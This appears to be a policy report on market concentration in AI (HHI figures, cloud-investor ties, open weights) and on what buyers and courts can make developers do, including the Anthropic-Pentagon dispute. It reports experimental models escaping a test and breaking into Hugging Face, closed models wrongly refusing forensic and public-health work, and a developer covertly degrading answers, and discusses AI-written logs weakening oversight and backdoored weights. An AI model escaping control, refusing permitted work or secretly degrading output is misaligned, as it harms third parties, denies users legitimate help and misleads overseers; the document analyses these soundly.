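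Neither interest proves the 88% figure wrong, but the figure has two more important limits. It is a year old in a market where the leader changes often, and it covers only calls to hosted models. It excludes, for example, a hospital that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, so it doesn't measure how much open-weight models are used overall.

### A single number for concentration

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The calculation squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results:

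HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. When only the combined share S of the n largest firms is available, the index must be at least S²/n, because the sum of their squared shares is smallest when the shares are equal. Three firms that together hold 74% of a market give at least 74²/3, or about 1,825, and three that hold 88% give at least 88²/3, or about 2,581.

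The 2023 US Merger Guidelines call a market highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is above 1,800. Both examples exceed that threshold, the first only narrowly. Under the previous guidelines, which set the threshold at 2,500, only the second would count as highly concentrated. The calculation is more exact when each firm's market share is known.

| Layer and measure | Largest shares | HHI |
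|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 |
| Contract chipmaking, revenue, Q2 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | About 5,350 |
| AI chips, computing power shipped, Q2 2026 | Nvidia 62.5%, Google 25.4%, Amazon 4.6% | About 4,600 |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | Five US companies 71%, of which Google about 25% | At least 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure, revenue, Q3 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 1,350 to 1,400 |
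| Enterprise API use, US, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | At least 2,770 |

Cloud computing, which critics of big technology companies often treat as the main bottleneck, is now below the concentration threshold, while chips are far above it. Anyone who still uses the 74% figure will get this wrong. However, the cloud result covers the whole cloud market, and AI services make up only about a third of it.

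The index also treats firms as independent, yet Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it. When two firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab. Treating Anthropic and Google as a single seller of API access would add 2 × 40 × 21 = 1,680 points and bring the total to about 4,450. That overstates the effect, since a minority stake doesn't let Google set Anthropic's prices. But Google earns something when Anthropic wins a customer from Google's Gemini models, so it has a little less reason to compete for that customer. The true figure lies somewhere between the ordinary index and 4,450.

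The index also covers only one layer at a time. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, used annual filings to track US-listed companies across the layers of AI production. On average, the companies operated in a couple of layers in 2000 and in three or more in recent years, according to Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026). Google's 16% share of the cloud market is more worrying for customers because Google also makes chips, trains a leading model and owns part of a rival model developer.

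### Why there are so few suppliers

Fixed costs explain much of the concentration. A chip factory, a data centre or a trained model costs a great deal before it serves its first customer, and relatively little for each customer after that. This favours large firms, which can spread the initial cost over more customers. The OECD puts capital spending by the five largest US technology companies at $400 billion in 2025 and cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026, which the companies' own plans now exceed. A new competitor to Anthropic would have to match its recent spending, which has risen sharply. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

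Buyers need more than money to get the chips. TSMC's most advanced production lines ran at full capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August that demand far exceeded the growth the company could deliver, according to ITPro's *‘Now, compute is revenue’*. In a shortage, sellers choose whom to serve, and large customers who order years ahead have an advantage. Amazon's cloud division, for example, plans to buy another two million Nvidia GPUs.

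Software keeps existing customers with Nvidia. Developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA platform, and AMD says its own tools are not directly interchangeable with CUDA. A program called HIPIFY translates some CUDA code, but an analyst quoted in the Hindustan Times calls moving AI work away from Nvidia slow and costly.

### Cloud companies that invest in their customers

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Several of these suppliers are also shareholders, and the terms they agreed in 2026 link the two roles.

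In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years. In the same month Google agreed to invest $10 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. The investors can expect to get much of their money back as rent for their computers, and Anthropic gets to use computers it could not have bought outright.

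Microsoft and OpenAI, by contrast, loosened their ties. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and held about 27% of the company after it restructured in October 2025. In April 2026 the two changed their agreement so that OpenAI could sell its products on any cloud. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

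Chip companies now help with the financing too. Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google, guaranteed $30 billion of a $35 billion deal for Anthropic to lease TPUs. SpaceX, which trains models that compete with Claude and Gemini, rents data centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

These arrangements both reduce and increase concentration. Without them there might be no independent frontier developers, since Anthropic could not have paid for a tenfold increase in compute with customers' payments alone. But they also give a few cloud companies income from almost every developer's success and influence over when a developer gets its next batch of chips. The index reflects only the first effect, because it counts Anthropic as a separate firm. The later discussion of remedies covers the tools competition authorities have for examining such stakes.

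### What happens if AI does the research?

So far the developers have also depended on skilled researchers, who are scarce and can leave for a rival, refuse to work on a project or tell a journalist what the company is doing. If AI systems take over most of the work of building better AI systems, companies will need fewer researchers, and control could become more concentrated in two ways.

Control can also become concentrated inside each company. AI labour is much cheaper than expert human labour, so a company can lay off or sideline researchers for ordinary commercial reasons, and one that keeps them may fall behind competitors that do not. The few executives who remain in charge would face less criticism from people who understand the work, and fewer potential whistleblowers. Outside oversight would also weaken if AI systems wrote the incident reports and logs that boards, auditors and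 regulators rely on. A criminal, or a government that wants control of the company, could more easily bribe or threaten this smaller group.

The other is between companies. Rivals can hire away a company's talented researchers but can't take its data centres, so if progress depends mostly on how many AI researchers a company can run, the owners of the most compute gain an advantage they can use to extend their lead. The OECD lists self-improving capabilities among the features of model development that could make a lead last.

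There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen in full. Automation often makes the remaining workers more productive, which can make it worthwhile to hire more of them for a time. Companies or regulators could also use AI researchers for audits and internal scrutiny. Smaller developers might use the same tools to catch up, particularly if they discover research methods that need less compute. The argument about what happens within companies seems stronger than the one about competition between them, because it depends only on the familiar incentive to replace expensive staff, whereas a lasting lead also requires that rivals fail to copy what the leader learns.

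### Signs of competition

The OECD warns of concentration, but the same brief also contains some of the best evidence against a closed market. The number of developers working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers with a model offering the best quality at its price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically held that position for only a few months.

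AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, process far more text per task than chatbots do, so a customer's total bill can rise even as the price per word falls. The eight developers are also almost all from the United States and China. Still, one would not expect these figures from a settled monopoly.

Customers can now get the same model from more providers than before. The large clouds host models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as open-weight ones, so a company that dislikes one cloud's terms can move to another without changing models. The design-software company Canva has moved some of its work to its own models. This lets a firm with engineers and a well-defined task avoid depending on outside model suppliers, but it would work poorly for a hospital that sorts messages about every kind of illness.

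Nvidia's largest customers are also building substitutes for its chips. OpenAI unveiled its first custom chip, Jalapeño, in August 2026 and reported that it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as two Nvidia systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *From OpenAI To Google To Amazon*. The chip runs trained models but does not train them, and OpenAI will keep buying from Nvidia. Chips like this could greatly reduce Nvidia's share. They would do less to help anyone outside the industry, since their owners are already among the largest developers and cloud companies.

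### Four ways the market could develop

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) treats the structure of the AI market as unsettled. Gahntz, who advises the Economic Democracy Fund and is a fellow at Mozilla, writes with European policy in mind. The paper sets out four scenarios based on how interchangeable AI models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains |
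|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Application makers and firms with good distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | Low | Firms with rare data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers and their backers |

Generic AI resembles medicines whose patents have expired, which many factories can make. Brent Crude AI resembles oil, where one company's product is as good as another's but only very large companies can afford to drill. Chip and compute providers do well in all four scenarios. Gahntz also argues that only Big AI would justify the valuations investors have given frontier laboratories.

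Prices and customer switching would help to tell the scenarios apart. If models are interchangeable, customers will switch for a small discount, and no developer will be able to charge much more for a slightly better model. Otherwise, customers will pay heavily for the newest model, and developers can profit by offering it only to selected buyers. The budgets of companies that reach the frontier for the first time should show the cost of entry. A small developer that matched the leaders on a modest budget would point to Generic AI. Specialized Frontiers would require models built for law, medicine or engineering to keep beating general ones after the next general model comes out.

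Current evidence best fits the two scenarios with high entry costs. Spending on compute is growing several times over each year, so low entry costs seem unlikely at the frontier. It is less clear whether models are becoming interchangeable. The rapid changes of leadership that the OECD found suggest they are, but the 88% share held by three providers suggests that many customers still want one of the few best models. This matters to downstream institutions because a buyer could credibly threaten to change developers in the Brent Crude scenario but not in Big AI. In both scenarios, the buyer would still need the owners of compute.

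### What open weights disperse

Open-weight models are the main reason to think the model layer could avoid this concentration. The best of them trail the leading closed models by some months, and most come from China. For many tasks, independence is worth a few months' delay, but the delay can be a serious disadvantage for others, such as defending against attackers who use the newest models.

A hospital gains independence by running its own copy of a model with openly released weights. The developer cannot switch that copy off, and the hospital can test it for as long as it likes without patient records leaving the building. Even a hospital that rents its computers benefits, because several companies can host the same weights and compete on price.

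Open weights showed another advantage in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack, leading closed models refused to analyse the records because their safety filters misclassified forensic work as hacking. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to the World Economic Forum article. Kostanyan concludes that restrictions on capable models can handicap defenders. One case doesn't show how often that happens, and a closed developer could fix this particular problem by exempting verified security staff, though Hugging Face didn't have to request an exemption to use GLM-5.2.

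Open-weight models still need compute. If every US enterprise switched to them, the API shares above would collapse, but Nvidia's share of chips and ASML's share of lithography machines would hardly change. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) makes this point and adds that individuals can run the smaller models, but mainly companies and government agencies have the data, staff and computers needed to adapt large ones.

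A hospital's security team must also decide whether to connect the model to patient records. That decision is harder in some respects when the model was downloaded from the internet, because anyone can modify published weights, add a hidden backdoor and pass them on. Testers can examine an open-weight model more closely than a closed one, but they usually cannot see how its developer made it. Most releases omit the full training code and a detailed account of the training data, both of which the Open Source Initiative requires for an AI system to count as open source. Some public buyers may rule out Chinese models regardless of test results, which would remove most of the best candidates.

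A downloaded model also becomes outdated. Its owner can train it further on local data, but usually only a developer with a large budget can improve its general ability, and nothing obliges that developer to publish its next model. If the best open-weight developers stopped releasing weights, hospitals would keep the models they had but gradually fall behind. Control over new models would be as concentrated as before, even though many organizations held copies of the old ones.

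The strongest objection to open release is that nobody can reverse it. Because the developer cannot switch off copies that others hold, a hospital can keep using the model, but so can a criminal. Skilled users can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the developer cannot send a correction to every copy. Kostanyan accepts this but argues for judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. That test is sensible for a model well behind the frontier. It is less reassuring at the frontier, where a release may add the most new ability and could not be undone if the risk had been underestimated. Closed weights avoid this problem only as long as their owners can prevent theft.

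Open weights therefore spread control over how models are used quite widely, but do little to spread control over their production. That may be enough for an institution that mainly fears a supplier changing its terms or withdrawing the service. It does not address concerns about who decides what the next generation of models will be able to do.

### Two letters in July 2026

Open letters about both worries appeared in the same week. On 24 July 2026, 25 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They urged wider adoption of open-weight models and asked policymakers to expand access to computing, pay for datasets and testing tools, and avoid restrictions that might slow development. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Reflection.

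*Pacing the Frontier* came four days after the first letter. Employees of frontier AI companies organised it with help from two policy nonprofits, and more than 1,300 people signed it. The signatories warned that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, after which development could move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development, because no company or country wants to stop alone. Employees could lose this kind of influence if companies no longer needed them.

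Truthout criticises both. It argues that the first letter uses the democratic reputation of open-source software to promote releases that give the public a corporate product but no say in the data, labour or computers behind it. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all signed the letter. They have a commercial reason to support it, because cheaper and more plentiful models increase demand for their chips and cloud services. The letter may still be right about the benefits of open weights, but this is a reason to doubt that these companies expect open weights to reduce their own power.

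Truthout objects to the second letter because government-backed management of frontier AI could make a few companies indispensable, as they would define the dangers and help write the rules. The risk is real, since these companies know the most about their own models. Whether this happens would depend on who staffs and funds the body in charge. A slowdown that relied on independent inspectors would leave the companies with less discretion than they have now.

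The two letters are compatible for most models. A government could encourage the release of weights that lag the frontier while slowing work on the most capable systems. The letters conflict when a developer wants to publish the weights of a frontier model, because a later agreement to slow down could not be enforced on copies already in circulation. Truthout's deeper objection applies to both letters, since each is premised on private companies continuing to own the most powerful systems, and neither addresses whether the public should be able to limit or refuse those systems.

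## What can hospitals, insurers, courts and public buyers make a developer do?

Most institutions that use AI will keep renting it from the companies that own it. They can press those companies through professional rules, insurance, lawsuits, contracts and public purchasing. This pressure can change the model itself, the developer's terms of sale, or only users' conduct. So far it has mostly changed users' conduct, sometimes the terms of sale, and rarely the model. The clearest case of a changed model involves the US government.

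### Professional bodies

Licensing bodies have strong powers over their members. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. A lawyer who uses it should understand its limits, check its output, and get a client's informed consent before entering confidential details into a tool that learns from its users. The opinion is advisory, but state authorities can discipline lawyers who breach the duties it interprets. In April 2024, the US Federation of State Medical Boards similarly told doctors that they remain responsible for decisions they make with AI.

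Neither body has any power over OpenAI or Google. The confidentiality rule comes closest to affecting them, because a lawyer can avoid asking for consent by choosing a tool whose developer promises not to train on clients' data. That gives developers a commercial reason to make the promise. The duty to check output gives them no such incentive, because the lawyer does the extra work and the developer earns the same fee whether or not the answer was right.

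### Insurers

Insurers could encourage customers to choose safer AI tools by charging more to cover dangerous ones, but many have tried to avoid the risk altogether. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US policies, published optional clauses that let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI from a firm's general liability cover. The clauses took effect in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer exclusions of this kind, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time.

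Concentration helps to explain insurers' retreat from covering AI. Insurers can pay for one hospital's mistake out of the premiums of a thousand others, but not if all of them depend on the same model and it fails them all in the same week. An exclusion leaves the hospital with the loss, and would affect the developer only if uninsured customers stopped buying.

Some insurers sell cover made for AI instead. In April 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than an agreed standard. It might pay, for example, if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. Armilla tests the tool before offering cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in the United States in July 2025, links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard. A policy like Armilla's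 could suit the hospital with the triage tool. It would pay the hospital if the tool got worse after a change of version, and the premium would give the tool's maker a reason to test new versions early. There is no well-known case of an insurer's terms making a frontier developer retrain a model.

### Courts

When a model's error harms someone, courts have usually looked first at whoever relied on the model. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI was not a party. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Both decisions gave users a reason to be more careful but required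 nothing of a developer.

Courts can let people sue the company that supplies or develops an AI system, as well as the organization that uses it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed a job applicant to sue Workday, whose software screens candidates, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 a Florida judge ruled that a mother could pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over the death of her teenage son. That November the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, though regulators were also pressing it, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuit alone.

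Even a very large settlement may not require a developer to change its model weights. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries and to destroy the downloaded files, but it did not have to retrain its models.

Some responsibility will probably stay with the hospital however liability law develops. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, distinguish where people start and route a task from where someone reviews, signs and defends the result. An AI agent can take over the task without taking over the responsibility. They expect this when an answer takes a lot of work to verify, or when law or professional practice prevents anyone from passing on the responsibility. An organisation might then give an agent simple parts of a job, such as extracting data from a document, and keep the part that needs a signature.

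This gives the hospital some bargaining power, because a developer cannot sell a finished medical decision unless somebody will take responsibility for it. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that a platform finds it harder to absorb businesses that hold the evidence, review and sign-off behind an answer. They illustrate this theory with worked examples but do not test it against data. They also identify a burden on the customer, which they call rule debt. When staff write instructions for an agent, such as when to escalate a claim, those instructions become rules with no owner, version history or test record, but the hospital is still responsible for the results.

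### What customers have won by contract

Customers have had more success in changing terms of sale. In March 2023, after developers complained about its terms, OpenAI stopped training on customers' API data unless they opt in, and set a standard retention period of 30 days. In September 2023 Microsoft, citing customers' worries, promised to defend business customers against copyright suits over the output of its AI assistants, provided they used its built-in filters. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises within a few months. These indemnities are valuable to a publisher or a software firm, but they don't protect a hospital whose AI tool misses an overdose.

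Developers can also withdraw such terms when they release a new model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required that it be allowed to store prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if its software flagged a policy breach. It needed the data for its new safety filters. Microsoft ran other Claude models without any retention and restricted its staff's use of Fable 5 because of the requirement, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Microsoft could do this because its staff had other models, including older versions of Claude. A hospital that depended on Fable 5 would have had to choose between using the model and keeping to its privacy rules.

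### The limits that Anthropic made visible

Another dispute over Fable 5 produced a faster result. Anthropic had published a 319-page system card describing the model's tests and safeguards. In it, the company disclosed that it was limiting the model's help with frontier AI development, such as building pre-training software or designing AI chips. Users would not know when this happened. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced the passage on 10 June.

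Anthropic passed risky requests about biology or hacking to a weaker model. For requests about AI development, it planned to make Fable 5 itself give worse answers, by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, according to 赵's Chinese news report *被骂翻了！Anthropic认错*. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of its traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of the organisations that used it.

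Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the covert method "shockingly hostile". Will Brown of Prime Intellect pointed out that developers could not tell whether they had broken a rule, and that the limits might also distort safety tests run by outside groups. A tester who unknowingly received worse answers would publish wrong results.

Anthropic apologised the day after the release and made the limits visible, but it kept the restriction. Flagged requests now go openly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and API customers receive a reason for a refusal. Anthropic told Fortune's Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing systems and that it did not want foreign adversaries to catch up in chips and software. It had first hidden the limits because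 users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses. A hidden safeguard could be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests, so the company could release the model sooner. The visible version has to flag more requests, so some innocent researchers now lose access to the best answers. Willison welcomed the disclosure but wanted Anthropic to drop this type of refusal entirely.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic "reversed course", but it did so only on the secrecy. The change did not address his deeper complaint that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make". Konwinski proposes a shared research centre with enough compute to work near the frontier, so that scientists would not need a company's permission.

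Expert users with a large audience won this change, and no hospital, insurer or public buyer had to threaten Anthropic. The company had also just filed confidentially to sell its shares to the public, which made it a bad time for a dispute about secrecy. The critics could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the practice in its own document. If it had left out that passage, its customers might have kept getting worse answers without knowing it.

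### A bargaining example

A hospital that wants something dull, such as longer notice before a developer retires a model, cannot rely on public embarrassment. It has to make refusal expensive for the developer. Suppose hospitals want a developer to keep every retired version running for an extra year, and a rival already does this. All the numbers below are invented and cover one year.

Let n be the number of hospitals that would leave together, p the developer's profit from each, and C the cost of the change. The developer gives way if

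n × p > C.

It must also believe that the hospitals would go. Let s be what leaving costs each hospital and h the harm that it avoids by leaving. The threat is credible only if

s < h.

Suppose each hospital brings the developer $100,000 in profit, the extra year costs the developer $10 million, and sudden version changes cost each hospital $300,000 in retesting and errors.

| Who threatens to leave | Developer's lost profit | Cost of the change | Cost of leaving, per hospital | Harm avoided, per hospital | Result |
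|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | $0.1 million | $10 million | $500,000 | $300,000 | Developer refuses |
| 150 hospitals, each moving separately | $15 million | $10 million | $500,000 | $300,000 | Developer calls the bluff |
| 150 hospitals that share testing and migration | $15 million | $10 million | $200,000 | $300,000 | Developer gives way |
| The same 150, but the only rival is a weaker model | $15 million | $10 million | $600,000 | $300,000 | Developer calls the bluff |

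The 150 hospitals in the second row would all lose by carrying out their threat, so their number alone does not make it credible. It becomes credible when they share a set of test messages and switch together. But the threat loses its credibility if the rival's model is so much worse that switching harms patients, a harm included in the last row as an extra cost of $400,000 per hospital.

In every row with 150 hospitals, the change is worth making because it costs $10 million and saves the hospitals $45 million, or $300,000 each. The hospitals could cover the cost by paying about $67,000 each. If a good rival is available, no hospital would pay more than $200,000, the cost of leaving. Without one, the developer could charge each hospital nearly $300,000 and keep most of the benefit.

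The group is also hard to hold together. It needs only 101 members to make the developer's refusal unprofitable, so each hospital has some reason to leave the bargaining to the others. The developer could also offer 50 members a private discount of $50,000 each. That would cost it $2.5 million, much less than the change, and the remaining 100 members could no longer threaten enough lost profit. A purchasing body that signs one contract for all its members prevents this. US hospitals already buy many of their supplies through such bodies.

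The example assumes the developer cares only about profit. If the developer thinks a request is dangerous or wrong, C can be far higher than the engineering cost.

### What the US defence department obtained

Governments buy on a scale that no group of hospitals can match. US federal purchasing guidance of April 2025 directed agencies to write contracts that protect them from dependence on one vendor and stop vendors from training public models on non-public government data without consent. An executive order of July 2025 also covered how models behave, directing agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Vendors may meet part of that requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions.

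The US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, obtained much more. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the department's dealings with Anthropic in detail. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. Anthropic's ordinary safeguards can detect and block use it considers harmful, but in Claude Gov the corresponding software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

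Anthropic also loosened its terms to allow offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The department tested each new model before using it. Once the model was running, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. The hospital with the triage tool has none of these protections.

In a smaller episode in 2025, the US public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The model refused some of its requests, presumably because questions about disease can resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic worked with the agency and the companies that supplied the service to allow the agency's work. The change suited both sides, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency had to threaten to stop using Claude.

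### The two limits Anthropic refused to drop

The department's terms kept two restrictions throughout, barring it from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them, so it relied on the department's promise. The department had accepted both restrictions while giving the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

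That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that current models are too unreliable to control weapons without a human, and that the law on surveillance had not kept up. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life.

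Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to serve the department without the limits. If it refused, the department would either label it a supply-chain risk or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies. Amodei replied publicly that these threats were contradictory, since one implied that the company was a danger and the other that its product was indispensable.

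More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

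The designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts. Even so, Anthropic gave the courts evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

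### Two courts, two statutes

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Lin, who had allowed the Workday case to proceed, temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The federal appeals court in Washington declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the appeals judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against court interference in military supply during a war. The United States had gone to war with Iran days after the talks collapsed.

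On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public. Lin also found that the law gave Hegseth no power to make defence contractors boycott Anthropic in their other business. The department could still choose another vendor.

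Four weeks later the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that manipulation need not be malicious. It based this on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the department considered authorised. The majority also found that failed contract talks, not Anthropic's public statements, had caused the designation.

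Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). This looks like the better reading of a law against sabotage, because a buyer who knows about a limit can plan around it. But the majority has a reasonable answer when the limit is vague or can change in the next version.

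Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then the appeals ruling stands. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, defence contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it, and stop using it if the department tells them to. The firm worries that, by the same reasoning, a cloud company that warned it would cut off a government customer for unpaid bills might also count as a risk.

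### What the refusal shows about large buyers

The department could leave because it had other suppliers, and Anthropic let it leave. The agreement, worth at most $200 million over two years, was small for a company that went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The penalties threatened far more of Anthropic's income than losing the contract did. Anthropic still kept its limits, which suggests it believed giving way would be very damaging. It had told the department that removing them would erode the purpose its founders created it for. A firm that sells itself on safety might also lose staff and customers by abandoning a public commitment.

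The government never fully did without Anthropic. It briefly considered forcing the company to supply it, and the military used Claude to support operations in Iran after the talks failed. In April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. This dependence made the government's threat to leave less convincing, much as in the last row of the bargaining table.

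Supporters of the department see the dispute as one about who governs. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a military cannot plan properly if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Voters can remove a government but have no vote at Anthropic. This is a serious argument for letting elected officials set the rules of war, but a weaker one for punishing a seller who declines to take part when other sellers exist. If every frontier developer imposed the same limits, their terms would in effect decide what the military could do with AI, and the case for overriding them would be much stronger.

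The dispute should also worry anyone who hopes that powerful buyers will make AI safer. The most powerful customer any developer has dealt with used that power to remove restrictions. A hospital group with the same power might use it well, but buyers can use purchasing power to press for whatever they want.

### Rules for the firms in the middle

Many of the firms between a frontier developer and a hospital also change the models they sell. Williams and colleagues call a firm a downstream developer only if it modifies someone else's model, for instance by training it further or building software around it that extends its abilities. Such a firm can add a dangerous ability or weaken a safeguard, sometimes by accident, and so undo what a law required of the original developer.

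A legislature could regulate these firms directly and make them test modified models or report incidents, but they are numerous and varied, and many are too small to afford to comply. It could instead make the original developer limit what others may change, which is easier to enforce but may lead the developer to forbid useful changes too. Or it could impose no new duties, explain how existing liability law applies and publish voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, and some duties on original developers to limit the risks from modification whenever laws for those developers are passed. Governments should then monitor the firms that modify models and regulate those that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

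This is a sensible order for preventing catastrophes, because a few developers are easier to supervise than thousands of software firms. But it weakens customers' bargaining power, because a developer with a legal duty to control modifications also has a legal reason to refuse them. If a hospital wanted to train a model on its own cases, the developer could say no and cite the law. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring a written reason for each refusal and by approving some kinds of modification in advance.

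### Who can say no?

A developer that agrees to a customer's terms still needs someone inside the company with the power to carry them out. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, with something to lose if they fail to act. It calls on every company that builds or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public: who inside can say no, and who answers for saying yes; who outside checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

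Rosenbacke and colleagues want each answer to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop the system, which someone must have used or tested under observation. A company that has never tested such a power may say so instead. They examined fifty older arrangements, including referees in sport and the cord that lets any Toyota worker halt the production line, and found that almost all began as one rule adopted by one party. They therefore ask laboratories to start by publishing their answers, with binding contracts and laws to come later.

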